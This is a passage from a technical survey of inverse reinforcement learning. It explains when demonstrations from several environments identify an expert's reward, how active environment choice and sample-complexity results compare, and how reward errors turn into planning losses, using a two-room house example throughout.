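Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check before anyone collects a demonstration. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stack the results for all actions. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

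For the two wirings the rank is 3, as required. Of the nk equations, nk − 2n + 1 are left over as tests. The two-room house has one such test, but an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 61, so demonstrations in a second environment can also provide a fairly demanding check on the model of the expert.

Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 pairs of random environments they generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid, in which the agent's moves did not go as intended with probability 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

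Changing the expert's discount factor can help tell rewards apart, as changing the dynamics can. If the two-room expert's discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an expert who prefers Right presses button 1 in 71.1 per cent of steps instead of 62.2, while one who likes the button presses it as often as before. Rolland and colleagues show that two known discount factors are enough to identify the reward if and only if the environment would make a state-only reward unique. They would not help in the house with two floors, where the expert changes floor at every step whatever its discount factor.

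Even a deadline can help, if the reward stays the same throughout and the learner knows what the expert receives at the end. Suppose every expert leaves the two-room house after ten steps. On the last step, an expert who prefers Right has no reason to choose one button over the other and presses each half the time, while an expert who likes button 1 still presses it 62.2 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which a deadline lets the learner identify the reward. In this house only the last press of each trajectory is informative, so the learner would need many trajectories.

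### Transfer without the full reward

Some parts of a reward stay hidden in every environment, such as a part that depends only on a firm's productivity or on the weather. A learner may still be able to plan correctly without knowing those parts.

Suppose a learner has found a reward that fits experts in two environments and wants to use it in a third. Rolland and colleagues show that every such reward leads to the optimal policy in the third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Equivalently, adding the third environment's equations must raise the rank of the system by exactly n, which is just enough to determine the n new state values.

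They tried this in a grid where wind pushes the agent, and each of the 400 states combines a cell with a wind direction. After the learner had seen four experts, each under a different mixture of winds, more experts revealed nothing new about the reward. The learned reward was still not unique, but it produced the optimal policy under a new mixture. The condition also held for the simulated firms described earlier. Observing the two firms, with productivity volatility of 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict a third firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6, even with no restriction on the reward.

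### How different the environments have to be

A rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With limited demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed policies do not cause large errors in the solution.

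If the electrician leaves the wires alone but a fault makes the buttons do the opposite of what they should 1 per cent of the time, the new house and the original satisfy the rank condition. But in the new house, the expert who prefers Right presses button 1 in 62.0 per cent of steps, and the expert who likes the button presses it in 62.2 per cent. The table compares this fault with the swapped wires. The last column gives the number of presses at which the difference between the two experts equals two standard errors.

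| Second house | Expert who prefers Right presses button 1 | Expert who likes button 1 presses it | Second principal angle | Presses needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0° | No number is enough |
| Buttons fail 1% of the time | 62.0% | 62.2% | 0.46° | About 170,000 |
| Wires swapped | 37.8% | 62.2% | 53° | About 16 |

The angles come from a measure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) proposed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of state and action. The changes to the reward that demonstrations in one environment can't detect form an n-dimensional subspace. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines or planes to subspaces. The first is always zero here, because adding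 a constant to the reward is undetectable in both environments. The second is the smallest angle between the directions that remain after setting the constant aside. If it is also zero, some other change is undetectable in both environments, and the rank condition fails.

Suppose the learner finds a reward under which both experts fall short of optimal by at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent that plans with this reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, loses at most

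C ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. Replacing the swapped wires with the faulty buttons makes this guarantee about 12,000 times weaker, which is close to the ratio between the numbers of presses in the table.

The constant C is often very large. One of its factors is exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward. For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this factor is about 485 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the theorem covers the worst case and might be improved.

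They also show how badly a learner can go wrong when the angle is small. In their example, two states differ in reward, but actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, yet both experts are close to optimal under the exact negative of their true reward, because they have so little influence over which state they reach. A learner could adopt this reversed reward and then, in a third environment where actions do matter, steer away from the state the expert wanted.

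A second theorem guarantees that a reward learned in a single environment transfers, with limited loss, to environments whose largest principal angle with the first is small. In the house with faulty buttons, an agent with the button reward would press button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps, while the true expert presses it in 62.0 per cent, a difference that hardly matters. A house where watching the expert would add little information can therefore be a safe place to use the reward already learned.

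Simulations agreed with the theory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour placed one expert in a grid with a north wind and another in the same grid with an east wind, then tested the learned reward in a south wind and in a windless grid with the controls permuted. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle and improved transfer to both test environments. The simulations used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than most people could provide.

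### Earlier ways of choosing tasks

When the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose which version the expert should demonstrate in next. For example, a robotics lab can change the weight of an object, and a driving simulator can change the road surface.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an expert who always chooses the best option. Even in two environments, such an expert reveals only which option is better. If it always presses button 1 in the original house and button 2 after the rewiring, then b + 0.5c ≥ 0 and b − 0.5c ≤ 0. The learner can conclude that c is at least twice the size of b, so Right is at least as good as Left, but it can't tell by how much.

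A learner that can design any environment can do much better. For example, it can offer the expert a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, then adjust the odds until the expert switches. Amin and Singh prove that such a learner can approximate a reward over d states to within ε, up to shifting and scaling, after about log(d/ε) environments. For a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments, they propose picking at each step the one that most reduces the volume of rewards still possible.

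In Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person's reward has one part that stays the same across tasks and another that is specific to each task. The agent tries to limit how many times it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. This setup suits a working assistant, which often can't choose its tasks.

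Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's current knowledge of the reward is least useful for choosing a policy. The learner keeps a probability for each possible reward function. For each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest.

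Suppose a learner in the two-room house gives equal probability to a reward of 1 per step in Right and 0.5 per press of button 1. In the original house, always pressing button 1 is best under both rewards, so the regret is zero. In the rewired house, the best button is different under each reward, and if the learner starts in Left, every policy has an expected regret of 0.5. The rule correctly selects the rewired house for the expert's demonstration.

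Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze containing three goals and several squares of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in a single maze would never reveal the other goals. The learner found all three goals and most of the lava by moving the walls between demonstrations. The method doesn't waste demonstrations on rewards that could never affect a decision in the available environments, but it has no guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs.

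### Choosing by information gain

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) provides such a guarantee. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list with known dynamics, observes one or more trajectories from a soft-optimal expert there, and updates its reward estimate. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows the expert's temperature.

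The method first measures how much a demonstration in a given environment would reveal about a given change in the reward. As in the earlier test for undetectable changes, the learner treats the change as a separate reward and calculates how much better or worse than average each of the expert's actions would be under it. The information is the expected square of the sum of these differences over a trajectory, divided by the temperature.

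Replacing the room reward with the button reward subtracts 1 from the reward for Right and adds 0.5 to the reward for button 1. The original house provides no information about this change. In the rewired house, pressing button 1 gains 0.5 now and avoids a loss of 0.5 later, for an advantage of 1. In the house with faulty buttons, the advantage is only 0.01. Because the measure squares the advantage, one step in the rewired house provides about 10,000 times as much information about this change as one step in the house with faulty buttons.

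The learner chooses the next environment by comparing the information a demonstration there would add with the total from all past rounds. For each candidate environment, it finds the change in the reward for which the ratio of new to existing information is largest. This largest ratio is the environment's information gain, and the learner asks for a demonstration where the gain is highest. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the current reward estimate in an environment is at most its information gain times a factor common to all environments. The expert therefore demonstrates in the environment where this bound on the loss is largest.

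The calculation depends on the expert's behavior, which depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. The learner uses its current estimate instead, but this may be poor at first. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up phase, in which the learner visits the environments in rotation until it has enough information about every change the list can reveal.

The bound on the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This holds if the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds and the learner doesn't watch too many trajectories in each round. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate afterwards.

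In an environment that isn't on the list, a second error may remain, caused by changes to the reward that can't be detected in any listed environment but matter in the new one. More demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce this bias. For example, if every house on the list has the original wiring, such a bias would remain in the rewired house.

### What active choice added in experiments

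Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and saw one 100-step trajectory in each of 100 rounds. They then used each learned reward to plan in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs. For the evenly diverse set, they searched for ten environments with the same angle between every pair. In the unevenly diverse set, some environments were much more unusual than others.

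| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environments in rotation (round-robin) | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME, one policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
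| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the evenly diverse set, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment. Rotating through ten environments instead of using one cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing actively reduced it only a little further, to 2.86. Active choice helped more in the uneven set, where its loss was about a third lower than rotation's. There, the active rule mostly selected five fairly typical environments and the most unusual one.

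Reward learning from a single environment transferred worse than behavioural cloning in both sets. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but the two-room house illustrates a possible one. A clone repeats the expert's old behaviour, which may still be partly suitable, whereas an agent with the wrong reward optimises that reward under the new dynamics, and may do so at the expense of what the expert wanted. Some rewards that fit the original house led an agent to spend less time in Right after the rewiring than the clone did. Inferring a reward may therefore be worse than copying the expert when the demonstrations come from one environment and there is no trustworthy restriction on the reward.

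The angle between pairs of environments poorly predicted how much ten environments together revealed about the expert's reward. Rewards learned from the evenly diverse set transferred far better than those from the uneven set, even though its average second principal angle was only 0.03 radians (about 2°), compared with 0.57 radians (about 33°) in the uneven set.

The second test used 100 mazes on a grid of 49 cells, with rewards for waiting at any of three goals. Active choice from the first round reached the same worst-case loss with 20 trajectories as rotation did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

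The active rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, from which the learner can infer that all the cells the expert can reach are equally rewarding. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid these mazes, because no policy does much better than another there and the regret is close to zero.

The proof requires a warm-up, but in these tests it only made the results worse. How long it should last depends on the true reward, so Villin and colleagues couldn't calculate this and set it to a third of the rounds. The theory also doesn't fully explain the gains from active choice. Its guarantee for active choice is better than its guarantee for rotation only when there are more environments than unknown reward parameters that the environments can reveal, and both tests had fewer.

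Choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations is more convenient. It worked nearly as well as active choice in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than rotation.

All the experts were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, and the learner was given their temperature and the dynamics of every environment. The environments were small enough to list every state, and the learner had to compute an optimal policy for each one it used, which takes a lot of computation in larger problems. Villin and colleagues suggest using a neural network's last hidden layer as the features, but they haven't tested this.

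They do analyse an expert whose temperature differs somewhat from the one the learner assumes. The learned reward is then too large or too small by the same factor in every environment. This scaling error adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature, and collecting more demonstrations or choosing better environments does not remove it.

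## Fitting the reward and counting the trajectories needed

After settling which rewards to consider, a learner has to pick one that fits a limited set of demonstrations. If the reward in the two-room house depends only on the room, the learner can calculate it directly. The log-odds of pressing button 1 are half the reward for Right, so the learner doubles the observed log-odds. Most problems have no such formula, so the learner has to search for the reward.

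### The min-max loss

Most current methods go back to maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and developed further in 2010. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the loss as

L(r) = max over π of (expected reward of π + τ × entropy of π) − average reward of the demonstrations

where r determines both rewards. The first term is the most that a soft-optimal agent could collect if r were the reward, and the second is what the expert did collect. The loss is low when, judged by r, nobody could have done much better than the expert. The learner minimises over rewards while an imaginary agent maximises over policies, hence the name min-max.

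If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the loss is the feature counts of the soft-optimal policy for the current weights minus the expert's feature counts. A small change in the weights also changes the policy, but this doesn't affect the maximum to first order, because the policy was already the best one for the old weights. To reduce the loss, the learner moves against the gradient:

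w ← w + η (expert's feature counts − policy's feature counts)

where η is the step size. Features that the expert accumulates more of than the policy gain weight, and the others lose it. The learner then finds the soft-optimal policy for the new weights, measures its feature counts and repeats. It stops when the counts match. Abbeel and Ng's method also matches feature counts, but it does so with a mixture of policies for different rewards, whereas this one ends with a single reward.

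In the two-room house, let w be the weight on Right. When the agent starts in Left, its discounted count of steps in Right equals its probability of pressing button 1, and the loss works out as

L(w) = 2 log(1 + exp(w/2)) − 0.622w.

At w = 0 the policy presses each button half the time, so its count is 0.5, while the expert's is 0.622. With a step size of 4, the weight rises to 0.49, then 0.74, 0.86 and 0.93, approaching the true value of 1.

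The loss is convex in the weights, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. Most of the computation goes into finding a new soft-optimal policy in every round, which is itself an RL problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse a less computationally demanding loop in which the reward and the policy each take a small step per round, much as in GAIL and AIRL. They measure the regret of each, which is how much worse its sequence of choices did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The average of the rewards from K rounds has a loss within (reward regret + policy regret)/K of the minimum. Known reward updates have regret that grows like √K, as do known policy updates in some settings. In those settings, the excess loss falls like 1/√K. Running more rounds reduces this error, but not the error from having few demonstrations.

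The loop returns an answer even when the demonstrations don't determine one. Suppose the learner in the two-room house uses two features, with weight c on Right and weight b on pressing button 1. The loss then depends only on b + 0.5c, so the weights that minimise it form a line, and the starting weights determine which point on the line the loop reaches. From b = 0 and c = 0, every step raises b twice as much as c, because the discounted count of button presses is twice the count of arrivals they cause. The loop ends at b = 0.4 and c = 0.2. These weights reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, but after the electrician swaps the wires, an agent that maximises them always presses button 1 and stays out of Right. The loop would have stopped immediately if it had started from the expert's true reward, b = 0 and c = 1.

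### How the error shrinks with more demonstrations

Suppose again that the learner uses only the room feature and that this restriction is correct. If the learner observes n button presses, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n × 0.622 × 0.378). Doubling it gives the standard error of the reward for Right, about 4.13/√n.

The number of presses needed depends on what the learner will do with the reward. In a rewired house, the learner only has to know which room the expert prefers. It needs to know the size of the reward to decide on the earlier trade, which means giving up 0.3 now for a step in Right two steps later. The expert would decline that trade, but a learner that estimates the reward for Right at more than 1.2 will accept it.

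| Button presses observed | Standard error of the reward for Right | Chance of inferring a preference for Left | Chance of accepting the bad trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.41 | Under 1% | 32% |
| 1,700 | 0.10 | Practically zero | 2% |

The squared error here is 17/n, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same 1/n rate holds more generally, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards with d unknown weights. Once the number of expert trajectories n passes a threshold, both the squared error in the weights and the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the learned policy fall in proportion to 1/n. If the model of the expert is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, this divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, so a reward with 64 weights would need about 320 trajectories to bring it down to 0.1. Earlier guarantees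 for IRL gave a rate of 1/√n, under which a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate. Even if the learner knew the true weights to within a tiny neighbourhood, for some weights in that neighbourhood its squared error would be at least a constant times τd/n, with probability at least one half. This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct. The constant in the proof is about 0.00014, so the theorem establishes the rate but isn't a practical guide to how many trajectories to collect.

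How Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in the weights matters for transfer. They weight the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss, its second derivative in that direction. Where the loss is flat, as it is along the line b + 0.5c = 0.5, the curvature is zero and errors don't count. Their theorem assumes that no direction is flat, but they note that the analysis also works if the learner first removes the undetectable directions. A learner with both features can estimate b + 0.5c to within about 0.05 after 1,700 presses and about 0.002 after a million. Its estimate of c alone is no better than at the start, so it still can't determine whether the expert likes the room or the button.

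A small standard error doesn't justify the restriction on the reward either. The 1/n guarantee holds even if the expert actually likes pressing button 1, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward of the assumed form.

### When reward learning is behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning usually chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. The min-max loss looks quite different, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two are closely related. For a task with T steps and no discounting, the earlier formula for a soft-optimal policy becomes

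τ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s).

Adding this up along a trajectory and changing the signs gives

−τ Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ]).

Cloning minimises the left-hand side. The first two terms on the right are the min-max loss for this trajectory. The last sum is the effect of luck, meaning how much better the expert's next states turned out than the expert could have expected.

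Luck averages to zero over unlimited data, and it is always zero if the dynamics are deterministic. In either case, fitting a reward by the min-max loss gives the same result as fitting a policy by likelihood, provided the candidate policies are the soft-optimal policies for the candidate rewards.

Luck is also zero if the candidate rewards are τ log π for every policy π that a behavioural clone could choose. Each of these rewards only restates a policy, and every state has a value of zero under it. Min-max IRL over these rewards is therefore exactly behavioural cloning, for any dynamics and any amount of demonstration data. If a learner allows every function of state and action as a reward, the fitting procedure gives it no advantage over behavioural cloning.

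Restricting the rewards is one way to do better than cloning. In the two-room house, a clone that treats the rooms separately has to estimate two probabilities. About 38 of 100 presses occur in Left, so the estimate for that room has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. A room-only reward implies the same probability in both rooms, so the learner can pool all 100 presses, which lowers the standard error to 4.8 points. A clone that assumed equal probabilities would do just as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when the expert's reward has a simple form but its policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy is simpler.

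Another way is to use the dynamics. A clone learns which actions to take without checking where they lead, so small errors can carry it into states the expert never visited, where its errors grow. Max Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in the worst case, this error grows exponentially with the number of steps for a broad class of methods that ignore the dynamics. An IRL learner that knows the dynamics can plan a policy that matches the expert's feature counts. If the true reward is one of the candidates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner's loss is at most twice the largest error in estimating the expert's average reward under any candidate, plus a term proportional to the temperature. The estimation error falls only as 1/√n, but it doesn't compound from step to step.

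Random dynamics can also make the min-max loss need more trajectories than maximum likelihood, because it relies on the expert's feature counts, which partly reflect luck, whereas the likelihood depends only on the expert's choices. Suppose each button in the two-room house works 90 per cent of the time, and each trajectory consists of one press and the room it leads to. A learner that matches the time spent in Right then needs about 1.6 times as many trajectories as one that maximises the likelihood of the presses. But with random dynamics the likelihood is no longer convex in the reward in general, so the search for its maximum may fail. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random dynamics can be practical to compute while using as little data as possible.

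### What other results count

Many papers give a "sample complexity" for IRL, but they count different things. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives separate counts for the expert's trajectories and other agents' trajectories. The table compares the main results for a task with S states, A actions and H steps, and a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

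| Result | What the learner estimates | What the result counts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | d weights of a soft-optimal expert's reward | Expert trajectories | d/ε for a KL divergence of ε |
| Metelli and colleagues | Every reward under which a known policy is optimal | Queries to a simulator | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Komanduru and Honorio | One state-only reward under which a known policy is optimal | Samples of the dynamics | m² log(SA)/β², with at most m possible next states and a margin of β |
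| Lazzati and colleagues, offline | Bounds on the set of rewards that fit | Expert trajectories, and other trajectories separately | Independent of ε for the expert, 1/ε² for the others |
| Lazzati and colleagues, reward compatibility | The expert's shortfall under any given reward | Samples of the dynamics | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², or H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² in linear problems with d features |

Metelli and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the whole feasible reward set with fewer queries than the table gives. In each query, the learner picks a state, an action and a step, and a simulator returns a next state. A simple method that queries every combination the same number of times matches this minimum up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

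These counts are high because the estimate has to be accurate for every reward in the set at once. Two actions may differ only in their probabilities of leading to each of S next states, and for any such difference, some reward makes it matter. The learner therefore has to know the whole distribution of next states accurately, which explains the extra factor of S. The expert's behaviour has little effect on the counts, and the main version of the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the policy. The samples are needed to learn the dynamics, so a learner that can directly inspect an accurate simulator doesn't need them.

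Restricting the reward can even make the feasible set harder to estimate. Suppose button 1 in the two-room house leads to Right 50.1 per cent of the time and button 2 exactly half the time. If the reward depends only on the room, an expert who always presses button 1 must like Right at least as much as Left. A learner that estimates the first figure at 49.9 per cent would conclude that the expert likes Left at least as much as Right. Metelli and colleagues construct similar cases for state-only rewards, for rewards that stay the same at every step, and for rewards that make the expert's action better by a fixed margin. They stress that the problem is in recovering the whole set from estimated dynamics, and that these cases don't show that such rewards are impossible to learn.

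Komanduru and Honorio avoid these cases by assuming that some state-only reward, whose absolute values add up to 1, makes the expert's action better than every alternative by a margin of at least β in every state. The number of samples needed grows as 1/β². No number of samples is enough when the margin is zero, as it is for the expert who always stays put.

Their headline result shows only a logarithmic dependence on the number of states, S, but the full formula also contains a factor of 1/α, where α is the lowest probability with which the data reach any given state in one step. The probabilities of reaching the S states can't add up to more than one, so α is at most 1/S and the factor is at least S. The total is therefore at least of order S log S, which agrees with a lower bound that the same researchers proved in 2021 for problems with two actions.

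The formula is also conservative. For an expert who always presses button 1 in the two-room house, the margin is 1. With α = 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a requirement of about 12,000 samples. Someone who knew that the buttons were reliable could learn the wiring from four presses, one of each button in each room.

### Learning from a fixed record

Most applications are offline. The learner has a fixed record and can't query the expert or try actions itself, so it may have no data on what some actions do. Suppose an expert starts in Left and always presses button 1. The record shows the expert moving to Right and staying there, but not where button 2 leads. A reward of 1 for each step in Right fits this record whatever button 2 does. A reward of 1 for each step in Left would also fit if button 2 led to Right too, because the expert could not have stayed in Left.

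Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every possibility for the unobserved dynamics, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. The reward for Right is in both sets, while the reward for Left is only in the outer one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these sets are the tightest bounds on the feasible set that the record allows, however long it is. The inner set is never empty, because a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always fits, though that reward only restates the expert's behaviour.

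The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the accuracy ε. The expert is assumed to be deterministic, so one visit to a state reveals what it does there, and the learner only needs enough trajectories to include every situation the expert encounters. For a situation that arises in 1 per cent of trajectories, it takes about 300 trajectories to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The number of trajectories in the second dataset, which comes from an agent that may try other actions, does grow as 1/ε², because the learner uses them to estimate the dynamics. These trajectories don't need an expert and may be much easier to collect.

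With a finite record, the estimated inner set may include rewards that don't fit. A more cautious version of the algorithm accounts for uncertainty in the dynamics. With high probability, its inner set contains only rewards that fit, and its outer set contains all of them. This version needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues studied the offline problem in 2023. They estimate what *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes as a reward mapping, a formula that turns each choice of value and advantage functions into a reward. Their method needs on the order of H⁴S²C\*/ε² trajectories, where C\* measures how far the recorded behaviour differs from the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues object that Zhao's target requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches, which recorded data cannot establish unless they cover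 the whole environment.

### Problems with very many states

All the counts for the feasible set grow with the number of states, so they are useless for controlling a helicopter or a car, which has too many of them. In their later work on reward compatibility, Lazzati and colleagues show that a simple reward doesn't remove this dependence. In an example adapted from theirs, a building has 1,000 rooms, and each visit consists of one button press in a room chosen at random. The only unknown is the reward for pressing button 1, which is between −1 and 1, while button 2 gives 0. If the expert presses button 1 in every room, any reward from 0 to 1 makes its behavior optimal. If it presses button 2 in just one room and button 1 in the rest, only a reward of 0 does. The learner has to check all 1,000 rooms to tell these cases apart, even though it is looking for a single number.

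Grading a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible average removes the difficulty. With a reward of 1 for button 1, an expert who presses button 2 in one room out of 1,000 falls short by only 0.001, so the reward is almost perfectly compatible with its behaviour. To estimate the shortfall, the learner only needs to estimate the expert's average reward. About 740 randomly chosen rooms are enough to estimate that average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, whether the building has a thousand rooms or a billion.

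For tasks with more than one step, Lazzati and colleagues have the learner first explore the environment without any reward, until it can plan well for whatever reward comes later. It can then estimate the expert's shortfall under any proposed reward and use a chosen threshold to decide whether that reward is compatible with the demonstrations. In linear problems, where known features determine both the rewards and the dynamics, the amount of exploration depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The rates are the same for optimal and suboptimal experts. Lazzati and colleagues have no corresponding offline method for linear problems, because their offline definition of compatibility relies on a notion of coverage that doesn't carry over to that setting.

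Fewer trajectories are needed because the goal is weaker, and compatibility still can't distinguish the room reward from the button reward. Starting from Left, the two-room expert falls 0.38 short of the optimal return under both rewards.

### Planning less far ahead

When data are scarce, a learner can sometimes do better by assuming a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true value γ₀, which makes it plan less far ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from planning with the learned reward and the lower discount factor. For N recorded state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and R, and a set of |Π| candidate policies, the bound is

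(2R/(1 − γ̂)²) √(log(S|Π|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

The first term is the error from having few demonstrations. It grows with γ̂ because a learner that plans further ahead adds up errors in the reward over more steps. The second term is the error from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it disappears when γ̂ = γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀, especially when N is small.

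Xu and colleagues give overfitting as a further reason. They argue that |Π|, the number of policies that are optimal for some reward, rises from one at a discount factor of 0 to nearly all policies as the discount factor approaches 1. This doesn't follow from their definition, which lets the reward depend on the action. Any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor if the reward is 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for any other, so |Π| never changes. The argument from accumulated errors still holds, but the bound is too loose to help choose γ̂. With 100 states, 4 actions, R = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100, and even a million recorded pairs only guarantee that the loss is below about 85.

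The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of simulated grid, with ten random environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The discount factor that gave the fewest errors was below the true value in all four tasks and for every amount of data. It started high, fell sharply as the data increased and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, the learner needs to look far ahead to infer anything about states it hasn't seen.

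A learner can choose the discount factor by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward to 80 per cent of the recorded pairs for each of 20 discount factors. They then kept the discount factor whose policy best predicted the other 20 per cent. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

These tests measured agreement with the expert only in the environment where it gave its demonstrations, and a lower discount factor may hurt transfer to other environments. In the two-room house, a learner with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to the next step, so it can't explain the expert's choices by where the buttons lead. If its reward can depend on the button, it can only fit those choices by rewarding presses of button 1. That reward correctly predicts new presses in the original house, but it sends the learner to the wrong room once the electrician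 has swapped the wires.

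## Planning in a new environment with a partly known reward

An agent may have to act in a new environment while several rewards still fit the demonstrations. The expert may be unavailable, or acting well in the new environment may depend on something that no demonstration could reveal. The agent's potential loss depends on both where the learned reward is wrong and how wrong it is.

### How an error in the reward becomes a loss

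Let r be the expert's true reward, r̂ the learned one and e = r̂ − r the error. In the new environment, let π\* be the best policy for r and π̂ the best policy for r̂. By the learned reward, π̂ does at least as well as π\*. Writing r̂ as r + e and rearranging gives a limit on what the agent loses by the true reward:

loss ≤ (discounted total of e along π̂) − (discounted total of e along π\*).

If |e| never exceeds ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound is 4ε in the two-room house and 200ε at a discount factor of 0.99. An error that is the same everywhere causes no loss, because the two totals cancel. Loss comes from overestimates along the route the agent takes and underestimates along the route it should have taken.

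For a soft-optimal agent, small errors in the reward matter less than this bound suggests. Villin and colleagues show that the loss, including entropy bonuses, grows roughly with the square of the error, weighted by how strongly the error affects the agent's policy in the new environment. Suppose the two-room expert receives 1 per step in Right, but a soft-optimal agent plans for the rewired house using the button reward of 0.5 per press of button 1. The agent loses 0.24. If it instead uses a reward halfway between the two, with 0.5 per step in Right and 0.25 per press, the error is half as large and the loss falls to 0.06, about a quarter as much.

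A tiny error in the learned reward can make a perfect maximiser lose all of the available return. Under the halfway reward, both buttons are equally good. If the learner's reward is slightly closer to the true one, the agent always presses button 2 and loses nothing, but if it is slightly closer to the button reward, the agent always presses button 1 and, starting from Left, loses the entire available return of 1.

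### Rooms the expert never entered

Fitting a reward to demonstrations limits the error mainly where the expert went. A planner then searches the whole environment for high rewards, and it treats overestimates in places the expert didn't visit as real high rewards.

Suppose a new house has ten extra rooms, each truly worth 0 per step, and the agent can stay in any room it likes. The learner has the correct reward for Right, which is 1, but its estimate for each extra room has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any one extra room has a 16 per cent chance of looking better than Right, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82 per cent. When that happens, the agent stays in an extra room and earns nothing. Although the estimates are unbiased, the planner chooses the room with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose one whose reward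 is overestimated.

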